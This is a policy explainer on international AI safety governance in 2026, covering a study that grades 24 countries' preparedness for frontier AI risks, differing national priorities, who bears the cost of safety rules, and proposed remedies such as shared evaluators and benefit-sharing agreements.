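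### A study that grades 24 countries

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of Renmin University co-led the study with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had commented on the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier.

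The researchers looked for public evidence of 130 facts, such as whether a country has a channel for reporting AI incidents. They used what they found to grade each country from S (the best) to D on 22 indicators. For cross-border warnings and exercises, for example, a country gets a C for belonging to an international emergency-response network. It gets a B if it has an information-sharing agreement that covers AI, has issued a joint warning or guidance, or has taken part in a multinational exercise involving AI. An A requires an exercise and one of the other two, and an S requires all three.

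| Area | Share of grades that were S or A | Weakest indicator, with countries graded S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and implementation, 7 of 24 |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems, 6 |
| Cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and exercises, 7 |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting, 6 |
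| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment, 5 |
| Accountability | 27% | Data, supply chains and open models, 5 |

Governments did better at setting standards and joining international bodies than at work that needs specialists. High-income countries were clearly ahead overall, while upper-middle-income countries and the poorest group scored about the same. But the poorest group included only Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Verification has three indicators, so changing one grade for one of these countries would move the group's share by 11 percentage points. Kenya, the only African member of the safety institutes' network, wasn't in the sample.

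The grades measure whether arrangements exist and sometimes whether anyone has used them, but not how well they work. On legislation, a country with one state-level AI rule and one investigation of an AI product gets an A, while a country with a comprehensive national law gets a B if its regulators haven't yet investigated or acted against a product. Countries that publish little also do worse, because the researchers recorded a "No" when they found no evidence. Contributors included staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, so companies regulated by China had a part in assessing it.

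The World Internet Conference didn't combine the grades into a ranking, which was wise, because a country's rank would depend heavily on the criteria. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes population and military spending in its scores, and gives points for having a safety institute regardless of how many staff it has. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) includes the work of civil society groups and deducts points for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. Such studies can help a government find arrangements it lacks, but they don't show that one country is safer than another.

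### Four themes at one meeting

Governments with equally good testers would still disagree about what to discuss. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026) gives the full wording of the UN Dialogue's four themes. One covers AI's opportunities and its social, economic and cultural effects, and another covers unequal access, including training and basic digital services. The third, on human rights, covers transparency, accountability and human oversight. The fourth, on safety, is about making countries' approaches compatible, and its title doesn't mention catastrophe.

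National and regional statements differ in a similar way. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. India organised the New Delhi summit around seven themes. One was safe and trusted AI, and most of the others concerned skills, inclusion, science and economic development. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy puts development first. At the 2025 BRICS summit in Brazil, leaders asked for fair access to AI and respect for each country's right to regulate it.

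China has promoted AI safety and access to AI together. It sponsored a UN resolution in 2024 on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of its World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The World Internet Conference says the organisation aims for beneficial, safe and fair development. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the UN in September that countries should "shape AI development rather than be passively shaped by it", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

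Budgets are a better guide to a government's priorities than speeches, because speeches commit no money. Britain's October AI package was worth just over £600 million, of which about £415 million was for biosecurity, cyber-defence and AISI. HM Treasury also listed an extra £60 million to invest in British AI companies and £10 million a year to study effects on jobs. A government with three AI officials can't work on so many areas at once. If two of them spend a month preparing for a meeting on loss of control, they can't spend it on a crop-advice service or a complaint about a biased welfare system.

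A government's aims sometimes conflict. Keeping a model's weights closed makes misuse harder, but it prevents a university from adapting the model to a language that the developer neglected. Monitoring users can reveal an attack, but it means reading private conversations. Australian officials want American companies to train frontier models in Australia, which could give the government more influence over safety and help the economy. Copyright law is an obstacle, and many writers and artists don't want the government to relax it.

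### Who pays for safety rules

Many people in poorer countries suspect that safety rules will entrench the states already ahead. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power and produce most of its notable models. A limit on new frontier models would leave those two countries with the models they have and make it harder for others to catch up.

Poorer countries also have little say over the rules. According to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), the UN's scientific panel found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The American export controls in June showed that one government can decide who may use the best models, even among its allies.

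The usual reply is that countries with little capacity have the most to lose from weak rules. The panel warned that misuse of AI disproportionately threatens the Global South because governments there are less able to limit the damage. This is plausible, though the danger depends on the type of misuse. A country that keeps its land records on paper has less to fear from hackers, but an engineered disease could quickly overwhelm a weak health service.

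Both arguments can be right, because safety rules differ in who bears the cost. If frontier developers must test models before release, they bear most of the cost, and a country like Ethiopia gets some protection for almost nothing. A ban on open weights or a limit on chip exports costs that country much more. Suppose a ban spares a poor country an expected loss of 3 but deprives it of benefits worth 5. The country loses 2 overall and should refuse. If the host states also gave it access to closed models worth 3, it would gain 1 and could accept.

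### Remedies and the evidence for them

Countries could share evaluators instead of each hiring their own. The EU's AI Office already evaluates general-purpose models for 27 countries. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), an Australian parliamentary committee has proposed that evaluators should have "employee-like access" to frontier developers, and that companies training models abroad could meet this requirement through the safety institutes' network. The joint tests found weaknesses in other languages that an English-only test would have missed. They are evidence that large and small institutes can work together, but not that the smaller members made better decisions afterwards.

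A regional institute would suit neighbours that share languages and can't each afford a testing team. If ten countries each paid A$1 million a year, they could fund an institute about the size of Canada's. Medicines regulators in Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia have shared work in a similar way since 2013, assessing new medicines together while each country still makes its own decision. But drug companies hand over their data because they want approval to sell, and a frontier developer may not care enough about a small market to hand over its own.

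Staff exchanges can teach skills that manuals don't, such as recognising when a model has failed because of a faulty test. Governments have little experience to judge them by, since even Britain and Canada don't seem to have got far with theirs. Australia, a rich country, has hired people back from Silicon Valley for its institute, but a poorer country might train testers and then lose them to companies that pay several times as much.

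The evidence most directly supports funding for computing power, because AISI found that test results depend on how much computing the testers use. The case for access to models is more complicated. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, so one of the largest known gifts of access went to a country that already had plenty of it. Credits also let a government use released models but not inspect unreleased ones, and an institute that depends on a developer's gifts may hesitate to criticise that developer.

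Agreements that exchange safety duties for benefits have the best record outside AI. The Montreal Protocol's payments to developing countries helped it reach almost universal membership. Influenza is a closer parallel because the duty was to share evidence. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's network, objecting that companies used the samples to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed that countries would share samples and that manufacturers would set aside vaccines and contribute money. The companies have paid, but no flu pandemic has yet tested whether they would deliver the vaccines.

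A similar agreement on AI could give countries computing time and model access in return for reporting incidents and securing their own systems. The World Internet Conference recommends low-cost tools in local languages and long-term technical support, and would judge this help by whether countries use and maintain the tools. That is a good measure, but the study gives no results from any programme. Countries would also want a guarantee that the host state couldn't suddenly cut off their access, as happened to Australia in June.
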